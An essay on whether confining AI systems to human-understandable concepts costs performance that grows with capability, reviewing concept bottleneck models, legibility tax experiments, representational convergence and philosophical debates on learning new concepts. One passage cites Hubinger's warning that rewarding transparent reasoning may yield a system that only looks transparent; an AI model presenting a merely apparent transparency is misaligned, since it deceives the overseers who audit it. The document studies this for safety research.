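# Fixed and growing human vocabularies in the argument that legible AI costs performance

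## The argument that human concepts limit what an AI system can do

The bottleneck argument comes from AI alignment, the research field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. It holds that an AI system confined to concepts people understand must perform worse than one free to use any concept it can find, and that the loss grows as AI becomes more capable. Many proposals for keeping advanced AI safe depend on people checking how a system reaches its decisions, so if the argument is right, all of them reduce performance. Developers might well accept a small, steady loss, but one that grows with each generation of systems would leave careful developers further behind every year.

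The argument that legibility sacrifices more performance as machines improve assumes that people's stock of concepts stays roughly fixed. But people learn new concepts all the time, mostly from one another, and they may be able to learn some from machines.

### Concepts and legible systems

In this debate, a concept is a reusable unit of knowledge that helps a person or program sort cases, predict or act. The phrase "unit of knowledge" comes from Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a study of the chess program AlphaZero. In their example, someone who knows what a beak is can use that concept to identify birds. The concept carries useful information, and it is a unit because it leaves out everything irrelevant to that task. They also propose testing a concept by teaching it to another person or program and checking whether the learner gets better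 at a task.

By this definition, a concept does not need a name. An experienced chess player may recognise a kind of position without having a word for it. From here on, "human vocabulary" therefore means the set of concepts, named or not, available to the people who must understand a system.

A neural network, the type of program behind most current AI, forms its own internal features from data, and ordinary training does nothing to make those features match anything a person would recognise. A legible system instead bases its decisions on concepts in the human vocabulary. The simplest design is the concept bottleneck model, which scores each input on a list of concepts that people chose beforehand and then predicts from those scores alone. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) states the general requirement that if the concepts stay the same, the output should too. If a model labels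 a fruit an apple because it is small and round, then changing the background of the photograph should not change the label. The paper also warns that a rule with a thousand conditions can be perfectly well defined and still be too long for anyone to take in. Knowing each concept in a rule is therefore necessary for understanding the rule, but not sufficient.

Evan Hubinger's 2019 essay *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* gives an early list of reasons to want legible AI systems. It sets out Hubinger's understanding of the position of Olah, a pioneer of interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside neural networks. First, developers can audit a system before releasing it and discard it if it has learned something dangerous. Second, engineers who know why a system works can design the next one deliberately instead of by trial and error. Third, trainers could reward a system for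 how it reached an answer as well as for the answer itself, though Hubinger notes the danger that such training produces a system that only looks transparent. The fourth and most ambitious idea is to use AI as a microscope, where people study what the network has learned about the world and then act on that knowledge themselves.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) cites the European Union's AI Act, which mandates explainability for high-risk systems, and its data protection law, which requires safeguards such as human intervention when automated decisions have significant effects. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that working out what models are thinking is of "overriding importance".

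### Two overlapping sets

The usual picture of the problem, two overlapping circles, comes from Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google. Her 2022 keynote at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, was titled *Beyond interpretability* and argued for a language that would let people learn from AI. In the picture, circle H holds the concepts humans have, and circle M holds the concepts machines have. The overlap holds the concepts they share, and the part of H outside M holds the concepts only humans have. The bottleneck argument concerns the part of M outside H, written M−H, which holds the concepts only machines have.

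In *Model Interpretability & Editing*, a lecture at Stanford, Kim (2023) gave an example for each circle. "This dog is fluffy" belongs on the human side because everyone in the room knows what it means. Move 37 belongs on the machine side. DeepMind's program AlphaGo played it in the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players would not normally have considered the move, but AlphaGo went on to win the game. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) suggest that AlphaGo may have detected some general pattern on the board that people had never noticed. Nobody has yet identified such a pattern.

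Hewitt and colleagues expect that even the concepts humans and AI systems seem to share would differ on close inspection. They mention a unit that OpenAI researchers found inside a network in 2017, whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The researchers named it the "sentiment neuron", but what it tracks probably differs from the human concept of sentiment in ways that the familiar name hides. A system that seems to use human concepts may instead use concepts that are only similar to them.

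### Defining the cost

To say what legibility costs, fix a task and a level of technology, meaning the size of system that developers can build and the data they can train it on. Write P* for the best performance that an unrestricted system can reach, and P(V) for the best performance of a system that works only through a vocabulary V. The legibility cost is the difference:

C(V) = P* − P(V)

Requiring a model to be interpretable cannot improve on the best model available without that requirement. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) give the formal argument in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*. They leave interpretability undefined and assume only that someone has marked some of the available models as interpretable. The requirement is then a rule that the learner must choose a marked model. Every marked model also belongs to the full set, so the best model in the full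 set is at least as good as the best marked one. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) applies the same reasoning to fairness requirements, which also shrink the set of permitted models.

The reasoning carries over to two vocabularies of different size. Suppose people learn something new, so that V grows into a larger vocabulary V′ that still contains everything in V. Any system that worked through V remains available under V′, because a system is free to ignore the new concept. The best system under V′ therefore performs at least as well as the best under V:

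P(V′) ≥ P(V), and so C(V′) ≤ C(V)

In an invented example, an unrestricted system sorts medical scans with 90% accuracy, while the best system that uses only concepts it shares with doctors reaches 80%, a gap of 10 points. Doctors then learn one of the features that the unrestricted system relies on, and a legible system that may use this feature reaches 87%. The gap shrinks to 3 points, although the unrestricted system has not changed. If the doctors had instead learned something useless for reading scans, the best legible system would still have reached 80%, so the gap could not have grown beyond 10 points.

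The guarantee requires people to keep their old concepts when they acquire the new one. If learning it makes them abandon or redefine others, V′ no longer contains V and the inequality may fail. The guarantee also requires an ideal learner, one that always finds the best permitted system, and real learners don't. Dziugaite and colleagues split a model's error into two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best model in the permitted set. Estimation error is the extra error that results when a learner with limited data picks a worse model. Shrinking the set never lowers approximation error, but it often lowers estimation error, because a learner with fewer options is less likely to be misled by chance patterns. With little data, a legible system can therefore beat an opaque one. Adding a concept can also make a real system worse, and an experiment in which this happens does not refute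 the inequality, which assumes an ideal learner.

Requiring a legible answer can also increase the computing time needed for learning, even where the best legible rule is exactly as accurate as the best illegible one. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of conditions that must all hold. Such a rule is fairly easy to read. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, though, no efficient algorithm can reliably learn rules of this kind if it must also state its answer in this form. Efficient learning becomes possible if the algorithm can answer with a longer and much less readable formula.

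### The argument, premise by premise

With these definitions the bottleneck argument has five premises:

1. Capable AI systems use machine-only concepts.
2. Those concepts improve performance.
3. A legible system may not use them.
4. More capable systems have more of them.
5. The human vocabulary does not grow to match.

If some concepts are available only to machines, those concepts improve performance, and legible systems cannot use them, then legible systems perform worse today. This conclusion follows from the first three premises alone, and it holds whether or not people learn new concepts later.

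Superhuman performance does not prove that a system has concepts that people lack. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources: computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not yet have. Older chess engines, for example, beat the best human players largely by examining far more positions, using rules of thumb that came from human players.

The premise that machine-only concepts improve performance also requires them to beat every possible arrangement of human concepts, and sometimes they will not. Dziugaite and colleagues cite work by Cynthia Rudin, who has given examples of interpretable models that match the best opaque ones. However, *Concept frustration* (2026) describes how concept bottleneck models do worse when their lists of human concepts omit features that matter for the task. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026)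 reports that these models often trade accuracy for interpretability when the concepts are not expressive enough.

A legible system by definition can't use machine-only concepts, but overseers may not need a legible system. They might let an opaque system find the answer and then ask it for a legible justification. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried something close to this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained language models to solve grade-school mathematics problems in steps that a smaller model could check, and human readers working under a time limit also became better at judging the solutions. But the model solved fewer problems than one trained only to get answers right. They call this shortfall a legibility tax, and Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report 60% accuracy for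 the legible model against 80% for the other.

Kim and Lee then split the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution in checkable form without changing the answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver alone scored 57.0% and the pair 56.9%, while a single model trained to be both correct and checkable scored 22.3%. Splitting the work therefore removed nearly all of the loss in accuracy. The experiment was small and had no human readers, and Kim and Lee concede that the single model may have struggled partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. The choice of task is a more important limitation. Grade-school mathematics needs no concept that people lack, so a translation into familiar terms always exists. A solution built on a concept that only the machine has is harder to translate, unless, as some hold, a long enough description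 in existing words is always sufficient. The solver also remains as opaque as before, so readers can check its answer but still don't know how it got there.

The claim that the performance gap between legible and unrestricted systems grows also needs the last two premises. In the medical scan example, suppose the next generation of unrestricted systems reaches 96%. Better technology also lets legible systems combine familiar concepts more cleverly, so suppose a legible system with the original vocabulary rises from 80% to 82%. If doctors have learned no new concepts, the gap has grown from 10 points to 14. If they have learned enough for a legible system to reach 93%, the gap is 3 points. The new unrestricted system may have more machine-only concepts in either case, so whether the gap grows depends on how fast people learn compared with how fast machines improve.

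Some tasks also limit how much performance a legible system can lose. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a legible system that scores 80% can trail an illegible one by at most 20 points, however unfamiliar the illegible system's concepts are to humans. The argument is stronger for open-ended work, such as designing drugs, which has no such obvious ceiling.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs (2026) directly tested whether the performance lost to legibility grows with scale. They trained language models with and without an added layer that expresses each prediction as a sum of contributions from concepts. Every model size used the same library of more than 33,000 human-readable concepts, so the test applies to a fixed vocabulary. Across three orders of magnitude of computing power, the gap between the two kinds of model stayed small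 and constant, whereas the bottleneck argument predicts that it would widen. The largest model, Steerling-8B, came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing.

Besides the known concepts, the layer contains a much larger set of "unknown" concepts that the model forms for itself, and a residual channel for whatever is left over. The model is therefore not confined to human concepts, so this result does not seriously weaken the bottleneck argument. For Steerling-8B, known and unknown concepts together account for about 88% of each prediction on average, and the unknown ones may contribute a good share of that. The experiment shows that a partly legible design can keep pace as models grow, but it does not measure how strictly limiting a model to human concepts would affect its performance.

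### Do more capable systems have more machine-only concepts?

Hewitt and colleagues reject a view they call automatic convergence, which holds that today's differences between human and machine concepts will shrink as models get larger and eventually disappear. The view is based on how quickly language models have improved. Within a few years they went from barely coherent paragraphs to competent poetry, code and email, so the set of concepts they share with humans must have grown quickly. But the set of machine-only concepts (M−H) could grow at the same time, just as a student can learn everything her teacher knows and also a good deal that the teacher doesn't.

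According to the related Platonic Representation Hypothesis, models converge on one shared statistical picture of the world as they become more capable, whatever their design or training data. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) traces the hypothesis to work by Huh and colleagues in 2024 and reviews recent criticism. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that the usual similarity scores rise with model size even when the models' representations have not become more alike. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the models still agreed about which items lie close to each other. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports almost the reverse for language models, with strong agreement in overall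 layout and weaker agreement locally. It concludes that whether models converge depends on what one measures.

Even perfect agreement among models would not show that people share their concepts, because every large model could arrive at the same machine-only concept. The relevant comparison is between models and people, and the evidence there is mixed.

Larger language models seem to match human representations of language more closely. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews studies in which larger models predict human brain activity better. In one of them, the improvement follows the logarithm of model size. Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, compared five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, with human ratings of 766 Mandarin words and with the brain activity of one storyteller and 22 listeners.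 The larger models came closer to the human pattern, but unevenly, with the widest gaps in animacy, emotion and socialness. These gaps reflect how well the models capture what people mean, but give little evidence about whether the models have useful concepts of their own.

Hewitt and colleagues give two reasons to expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen. First, odd machine behaviour persists: a meaningless change to a prompt can drastically alter a model's answer, and people cannot reason about why. This is weak support for the bottleneck argument, because a quirk that causes mistakes does not improve performance, so a legible system could perform just as well without it. The second reason is stronger. Human and machine concepts could overlap more while machines were catching up with people, but machines that surpass people will do things people do not know how to do,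 so there will be more to explain. Some of that advantage may still come from raw computing power. According to Hubinger, Olah guessed at the same turning point in 2019. He expected the concepts inside networks to become clearer as models approached human ability, because weak models lack the capacity to represent the right concepts and rely on confused ones. Beyond human level, he expected the concepts to remain crisp but be "now quite alien".

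Vision research offers a rough test of this guess. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, examined hundreds of image-recognition networks, of which 111 were as accurate as people and four were more accurate than people. For years, networks that recognised objects better had also been better at predicting neural activity in monkeys' visual cortex. On one widely used benchmark, this trend reversed at about 70% accuracy, after which more accurate networks made worse predictions. The most accurate networks also relied less on the parts of each picture that volunteers had marked as most informative, and more on other features, such as background textures.

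By contrast, *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) finds that vision models which generalise better tend to match human brain scans better. Both results may hold, because the trend across all models can be positive even if the few best ones match less well. The reversal among the best models is more relevant to the bottleneck argument, which is about the most capable systems. But it comes from a single domain, and a background texture that helps a network pass a benchmark may not be a concept anyone would want to learn.

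How far human and machine concepts drift apart depends partly on what developers train for. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to attend to the parts of a picture that people consider important, the networks' strategies and decisions became more human-like, and they matched the monkey neurons better.

Some people in the industry expect the gap to widen greatly. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, a researcher at a leading AI company described a future milestone at which AI achieves things in ways "simply beyond our comprehension". The researcher said the system might do its best to explain itself and still fail, just as anyone would fail to explain a present-day language model to a ten-year-old.

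## What happens to accuracy when a model's concept list is extended

Researchers can directly measure how much accuracy a concept bottleneck model loses by being legible, because the developer writes the list of concepts. They can train one model that must use the list and another that doesn't have to, compare their accuracy, then lengthen the list and compare again.

### How a concept bottleneck model works

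*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) explains the design using the example of grading arthritis in knee x-rays. Each training example consists of an image, the severity grade that radiologists gave it, and their scores for ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. A neural network predicts the ten concept scores from the image, and a second, much smaller network computes the grade from those scores alone. If a radiologist notices that the first network has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, she can correct that score and the grade will change accordingly.

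On the x-rays, the best bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.418 on the grading scale, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network trained without concepts. Making the model legible therefore did not reduce accuracy and may have slightly improved it, which can happen when training data is limited. The concept list was also unusually complete, since radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade.

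The second task was to identify which of 200 species a bird in a photograph belonged to, using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The ordinary network was right 82.5% of the time. The bottleneck models scored between 75.7% and 80.1%, depending on how Koh and colleagues trained them. Their highest score came from training both networks together, which allows the concept scores to change in whatever way helps to identify the species.

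### How much of the accuracy comes from the concepts

The bird photographs became the standard test for these models, and recent work suggests that the small gap of 2020 was misleading. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) gave simple classifiers only the attributes that a human annotator had recorded for each photograph. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds correctly. Bottleneck models commonly score above 70% on the same birds, so they must be using information beyond those attributes.

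The way researchers label the data explains part of this. Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same attributes, by majority vote. A network that recognises the species from the whole picture can then predict all 112 attributes without using the beak or the wing. Saralajew and colleagues tested this by restricting a network so that each concept score depended on one small patch of the image. The accuracy they could recover from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, the network often scored wing, body and tail attributes from the bird's head, which is a good clue to the species.

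If 37.5% is the highest accuracy the listed attributes allow, legibility lowers accuracy on this task by 40 points or more, instead of the 2 to 7 points measured in 2020. The true loss is probably smaller, because only one person annotated each photograph, so some labels are wrong, and yes-or-no labels discard shades of difference that a person could see. Still, a small gap on this benchmark is poor evidence that human concepts are enough for the task.

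*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that restricting a model to listed concepts still often lowers accuracy. It also reports that many designs narrow the gap with a side channel, which makes the model less legible because unlisted information can reach the answer.

### Longer lists and better lists

*Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) tested how accuracy changes with the size of the list by training models on random subsets of the concepts in two image datasets. As the number of concepts grew, accuracy rose for models that combine concepts flexibly, for example in a weighted sum, but fell for models that apply strict logical rules. A rule that requires A, B and C all to hold gives the wrong answer if the model misdetects any one of them, and a longer list gives more chances for error.

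Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, found the same problem in a system that checks Sudoku boards against 27 conditions. When they made the images harder to read, each condition's detector became only a few points less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one detector error rose from a quarter to more than half. These are failures of trained models, so they don't contradict the rule that a larger vocabulary never lowers the best achievable accuracy.

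Skirzyński and colleagues also built a task in which they knew exactly which concept was missing. The model had to sort pictures of imaginary robots into two types, and seven features of the robots' bodies determined the type. An ordinary network reached 88%. A bottleneck model with the right seven concepts reached 84.5% by itself, and 92.0% when a simulated user corrected every mistaken concept score. Comparing the 92.0% with the ordinary network's 88% favors the bottleneck model, because the ordinary network had no such help.

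They then replaced one concept, whether the feet are pointy or flat, with the six foot shapes that appeared in the training pictures. The list grew from 7 entries to 12, but 40% of the test robots had a foot shape that was not on it. Even with every concept score corrected, the model reached only 85.7% accuracy. On the robots with unlisted feet it scored 77%, against 91% with the original list. Three other, more elaborate designs that let some image information bypass the list also failed to beat the ordinary network.

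The length of a concept list is a poor measure of how much a vocabulary covers. The single concept "pointy" covers foot shapes that nobody has seen yet, while a list of six specific shapes covers only those six. For the bottleneck argument, a few general concepts could therefore be more useful to people than many narrow ones.

### When a missing concept distorts the others

The missing foot shape did not change the other robot concepts. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini and colleagues describe hidden concepts that also upset the relations among the known ones. They imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, the distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving towards one pole always means moving away from the other, but when the traveller dives into the ocean, both distances shrink at once.

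The geometry is simple. Take the Earth's radius as 1 and measure both distances along the sphere at the traveller's depth d. Together they make up half the circumference of that sphere:

distance to North Pole + distance to South Pole = π(1 − d)

At the surface, the two distances always add up to π, so shortening one lengthens the other by the same amount. Diving lowers the sum, so both distances can fall. Without the concept of depth, the traveller can't explain how both could fall at once. The puzzle would not arise on a flat Earth, because depth would affect neither distance.

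Parisini and colleagues define frustration by the signs of the three relations among two known concepts and a hidden one. A relation is positive if the two concepts tend to rise together, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The three concepts are frustrated if the product of the signs is negative. In the example, the two distances oppose each other and depth opposes both, so all three signs are negative and so is their product. Someone who knew only that depth opposes both distances would expect the distances to rise and fall together, which contradicts what the traveller has always observed.

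One way to look for frustration in a real network is to compare the known concepts with features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the network's internal activity into many separate features. Each comparison is weighted by how strongly it bears on an opaque model's answers in uncertain cases, which gives a score from 0 to 1. Over 50 simulations of each world, the score averaged 0.198 for the round Earth and 0.126 for the flat one. The difference was statistically significant, but the flat world should contain no frustration, so a single score is hard to interpret without a baseline.

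#### How hidden concepts affect accuracy

Parisini and colleagues also derive a formula for the best accuracy obtainable from the known concepts alone. It assumes that concepts vary along bell curves and that a weighted sum of them, plus random noise, determines a yes-or-no answer:

accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) · arctan √[(T₁ + 2T₂ + T₃) / (T₄ + σ²)]

The known-known part, T₁, is the signal from the known concepts. The known-unknown part consists of T₂ and T₃, and exists because hidden concepts can be correlated with known ones. T₃ measures how much of the hidden concepts' signal can be recovered from the known concepts. T₂ is positive if that recovered signal moves the answer in the same direction as the known concepts do, and negative if it moves the answer in the opposite direction. The unknown-unknown part, T₄, is the hidden signal that can't be recovered from the known concepts, and σ² is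 the noise.

An invented example illustrates the formula. Suppose the answer is yes whenever a known score K and a hidden score H add up to more than zero. H is some multiple r of K, plus an independent part that varies as much as K does, and there is no noise. Then T₁ and T₄ are both 1, T₂ is r, and T₃ is r². If H is unrelated to K (r = 0), the best accuracy from K alone is 75%. If H tends to rise with K (r = 0.5), it is 81%, because K partly stands in for H. If H tends to fall as K rises (r = −0.5), it is 65%. Learning H as well would raise accuracy to 100% in every case, so it adds 25, 19 or 35 percentage points, depending on how H relates to K.

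In 600 simulated datasets, bottleneck models averaged 69.9% accuracy when the hidden concepts contradicted the relations among the known ones, and 71.8% when they reinforced those relations. An opaque model scored about 93.6% in both conditions, so contradiction had not made the task itself harder. The bottleneck models reached 78.3% when the hidden concepts were independent of the known ones, so correlation of either kind lowered their accuracy. Contradiction accounts for only about two points of their roughly 24-point gap to the opaque model.

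#### Sarcastic headlines and seabirds

Two experiments used real data. In the first, models had to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. The known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, which oppose each other, and the hidden concept was the intensity of sentiment, which rises with both. In the second, models had to tell gulls from terns in 887 photographs. The known concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, which tend to occur together. The hidden concept was a solid wing pattern, which is more common in birds with white upperparts but less common in birds with a gull-like shape. Each experiment compared a model that had only the two known concepts with one that had all three.

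| Task | Accuracy with two concepts | Accuracy with three | p-value for the gain | Frustration score with two | Frustration score with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 72.8% | 80.5% | 0.058 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Gulls and terns | 63.9% | 75.5% | 0.097 | 0.068 | 0.006 |

The gains in accuracy are large, but neither is statistically significant at the usual threshold (p < 0.05). The fall in frustration just meets that threshold, with p = 0.0488 in both tasks. Neither experiment tried adding a third concept that was useful but not frustrating, so some or all of the gain may have come from having more information.

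The fall in frustration matters more for the question of growing vocabularies. Frustration here concerns only the two original concepts, and it nearly vanished once the model had the third. The network had come to represent the original two differently. Adding a concept without changing the old ones is called enrichment, while changing what the old concepts mean or how they relate is called restructuring. Science students often face restructuring when a lesson contradicts what they believe. The flat-Earth traveller can keep both distances after learning about depth, but must give up the belief that one always grows as the other shrinks, along with any navigation rule that depended on it. People who adopt a concept from a machine may also have to give up old beliefs and rules, and counting the new concepts would not reveal this.

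The values of separate concepts also need not add up. If the task is to say whether two fair coin tosses match, seeing one coin is no better than guessing, but seeing both gives the answer. When two concepts carry the same information, the second adds nothing to the first. The gain from people learning all the machine-only concepts therefore can't be calculated by testing each one separately and adding up the results.

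### Finding the missing concepts

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a 2024 method that adds unnamed quantities to capture information missing from the concept list, then tries to match those quantities to human concepts.

In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) build a concept list from nothing, one concept at a time. They start with an opaque "teacher" model for the task and a large pool of unnamed features from a sparse autoencoder. In each round, they find the examples on which the bottleneck model differs most from the teacher, and collect the features active in the parts of those inputs that influence the teacher's answer but not the bottleneck model's. Then they add the feature that best accounts for the remaining disagreement and retrain. On a set of everyday images, round 11 added a feature for toothed chains, which helped with chainsaws,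 and round 15 added one for small spheres, which helped with golf balls.

On most of six image datasets, the finished models matched the teacher's accuracy, and on two they came within two points of it. Early additions helped most. On three of the datasets, 27 concepts or fewer were enough to reach 90% of the model's final accuracy. For skin lesions, the model needed 135 concepts to reach 90% and more than twice as many to reach 98%. If that pattern is typical, people could recover much of the lost performance on ordinary tasks by learning a few dozen concepts, but specialised fields would need far more concepts.

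People must understand the features for this near-zero gap to show that legibility barely affects accuracy, but AnyBottle selects features without considering whether people understand them. An automated tool names the features afterwards, and Stammer and colleagues say that checking those names is still an open problem. They did test how well descriptions fit the features for news and biomedical texts. One language model described each feature, and another used the description to predict where the feature would be active in new documents. With their better teacher, the correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.47 for news and 0.53 for biomedical texts, so the descriptions captured some of the variation but missed most of it.

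Steerling-8B, Guide Labs' partly legible language model, applies the idea on a much larger scale. The Guide Labs team extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents and merged them into the roughly 33,000 known concepts that the model trains on. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* reports that the model formed about 100,000 more concepts by itself, or about three for every known one, and presents a sample of 50. An engineer can see how much one of these discovered concepts mattered to a prediction even if no one yet knows what it means.

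### Listed concepts and learned concepts

A concept's label may not describe what the model computes. Skirzyński and colleagues also trained robot-sorting models on concepts that another AI system had labelled. The standard bottleneck model's accuracy was 71.9%, but it fell to 53.6% when they replaced all the model's uncertain concept scores with the true values. Rounding the model's own scores to yes or no caused a similar drop. A person reading the labels could not have known that the exact scores carried extra information about the answer.

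Even an accurate label does not show that anyone has learned the concept. The teaching test that Schut and colleagues proposed would show this for any given entry if the learner were a person. None of the experiments above taught anyone a new concept. Where a user was supposed to correct the model, the corrections came from stored labels, simulated experts or another AI system. The gain in accuracy from a new entry is therefore an estimate of what a legible system could gain if people learned the concept, and does not show whether they can.

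## Whether people can learn every concept a machine can use

Whether people can learn what machines know depends on what counts as the human vocabulary, and the phrase can refer to three sets of different size. The current vocabulary is the set of concepts people have today. The definable vocabulary also includes every concept that someone could build by combining current ones, even if nobody has done so yet. The learnable vocabulary adds any concept that people could acquire in some other way, for instance through practice or from examples. Each set contains the one before it, and a larger vocabulary never lowers the best achievable performance, so the legibility cost can only fall or stay level from one set to the next:

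C(current) ≥ C(definable) ≥ C(learnable)

For the current vocabulary, the bottleneck argument is that legible systems perform worse now because machines use concepts nobody has learned yet. To predict a growing loss, its supporters must also assume that people won't learn those concepts. For the definable vocabulary, the argument requires machine concepts that no combination of existing concepts can express. For the learnable vocabulary, it requires concepts that no person could ever learn, with any teaching or amount of study. The claim about the current vocabulary is the easiest to defend, but only the claim about the learnable vocabulary would imply a permanent loss.

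### Describing a machine concept in existing words

Hewitt and colleagues reject the view that people already have all the words they need to understand AI. Its supporters observe that people often learn something new without coining a word, by combining things they already know into a longer description. If this always works, researchers only need to find ways to explain machine concepts in plain language.

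Everyday learning gives the view some support. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) describes fierljeppen, a Dutch sport in which contestants try to cross a canal by jumping onto a pivoting pole and landing as far away as they can. That one sentence of familiar words gives a reader who had never heard of the sport at least a rough concept of it. The philosopher Jerrold Katz proposed a similar but more general principle, that people can translate anything they can say in one language into any other without losing meaning. According to *Philosophy and Translatability* (Enos, 2022), linguists' counterexamples seriously damage the principle as Katz stated it, but a slightly weaker version might survive.

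If existing words suffice, every machine concept belongs to the definable vocabulary. A legible system could then copy an opaque one without losing performance by replacing each machine concept with its definition. But the length of these definitions is a problem. If it takes five concepts to define a machine concept, five more to define each of those, and so on for four levels, the full definition in familiar terms has 5⁴ = 625 parts.

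Hewitt and colleagues accept that any concept may have a description, but they expect many descriptions to be long and cumbersome. They ask the reader to imagine having no word for "house" and having to describe one every time. This would be slow and make it hard to form further ideas such as "houseboat" and "courthouse". Chess players would have the same difficulty discussing a game without words like "fork" and "pin".

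Long descriptions are hard to handle because working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, has room for only a few items. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at once, so it can't form a concept that needs six. If it first puts the six symbols into two groups of three and gives each group its own symbol, which psychologists call chunking, the same concept needs only two symbols. The six-symbol definition existed from the start, but the mind couldn't use it until it had learned the two intermediate concepts.

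An auditor could write out all 625 parts of the concept on paper, rather than hold them in memory, and check them one by one. That might be enough to review a single decision, but the written description would not let her recognise new cases quickly or build further concepts on this one.

A more basic difficulty is that people can't define most of their own everyday concepts. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the example of "to paint", which doesn't just mean to cover a surface with paint, because a paint factory that explodes and covers the bystanders has not painted them. Rule and Piantadosi agree with Fodor that decades of trying to define such concepts have had little success, apart from terms like "prime number" that people designed to be definable. If nobody can define "paint" in other words, there is little reason to expect a definition of whatever AlphaGo may have detected before move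 37. The short machine-written descriptions of AnyBottle's features also left a lot out, although longer ones might have done better.

### Fodor's argument that nobody learns a new primitive concept

If people can't define every useful machine concept, they will have to learn some concepts that they can't define. Fodor spent more than thirty years arguing that this is impossible. His target was the primitive concept, meaning one that isn't built out of other concepts. Carey (2014) quotes a summary of his argument by the philosopher Georges Rey, which has three premises:

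1. All learning consists of forming hypotheses and confirming them.
2. A learner can form a hypothesis only by combining concepts she already has.
3. The concepts behind simple words, such as "dog", are not combinations of other concepts.

In a typical laboratory experiment, people see shapes of various sizes and colours and have to work out which ones count as a "dax". Suppose the answer is "anything small or red". To test that hypothesis, a learner must already have the concepts "small", "red" and "or". The examples show her which combination the word refers to, but she could have thought of the combination without them. She can't learn a primitive concept this way. To learn what a carburettor is, for example, she would have to test the hypothesis that the word applies to carburettors, and she can't think of that hypothesis unless she already has the concept. Rule and Piantadosi compare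 this to programming in Python, where nothing anyone writes enables the language to express something it couldn't express before.

Fodor concluded that nearly all the concepts behind single words are innate, including "carburettor". In 1981 he was still uneasy, writing, "I don't expect you to be convinced. I am not convinced myself." By 2008 he had extended the argument to combinations of concepts. He reasoned that anyone who can consider whether a word means "green or triangular" already has that concept, so nobody learns it by testing the hypothesis.

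Fodor distinguished learning a concept from acquiring one, which makes his conclusion less drastic for machine concepts than it sounds. He thought that experience could trigger a concept without the learner reasoning her way to it. Later he suggested that people learn a rough stereotype and that the brain then automatically settles on a nearby concept. On either account, people could come to use a machine concept as they came to use "carburettor". Biology would limit which concepts they could acquire, but Fodor's argument gives no way to tell whether a particular machine concept is within that limit.

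Hilary Putnam objected that evolution would have had to anticipate every future culture and technology to equip people with all these concepts. Rule and Piantadosi reply that this objection makes the conclusion look absurd without showing where the reasoning fails. In *Learning Matters*, Margolis and Laurence argue that Fodor fails to show that concept learning is impossible, and that his biological alternative doesn't work.

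Some philosophers accept that learners test hypotheses but deny that this is circular. Deigan (2023), in *Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo*, finds that Fodor's argument tacitly assumes that anyone who does something must already have had the ability to do it. This is false, since a beginner can hit a bullseye by luck. Many models of the mind generate hypotheses partly at random, so a learner might stumble on a hypothesis that she could not have produced reliably. If it fits the evidence and she remembers it, she can then use it at will, and in that sense she has gained a concept.

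Weiskopf, in *The origins of concepts*, describes several mechanisms that would produce new primitive concepts. In one, as Rule and Piantadosi explain it, a person starts from an indirect description, such as "the thing I had for lunch", and then forms a new symbol for that kind of thing, a sandwich. The new symbol doesn't mean the same as the description, since tomorrow's lunch may be pizza. People can already describe machine concepts indirectly, for example as "whatever makes this feature of the network active". They can use such a description to look for examples of the concept, but they would need many examples to learn it.

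### How children learn to count

Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, has given the most detailed answer to Fodor. She denies that a learner must be able to state a hypothesis before acquiring the concepts in it. In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011), she explains a process she calls Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Her main example is how children come to understand whole numbers.

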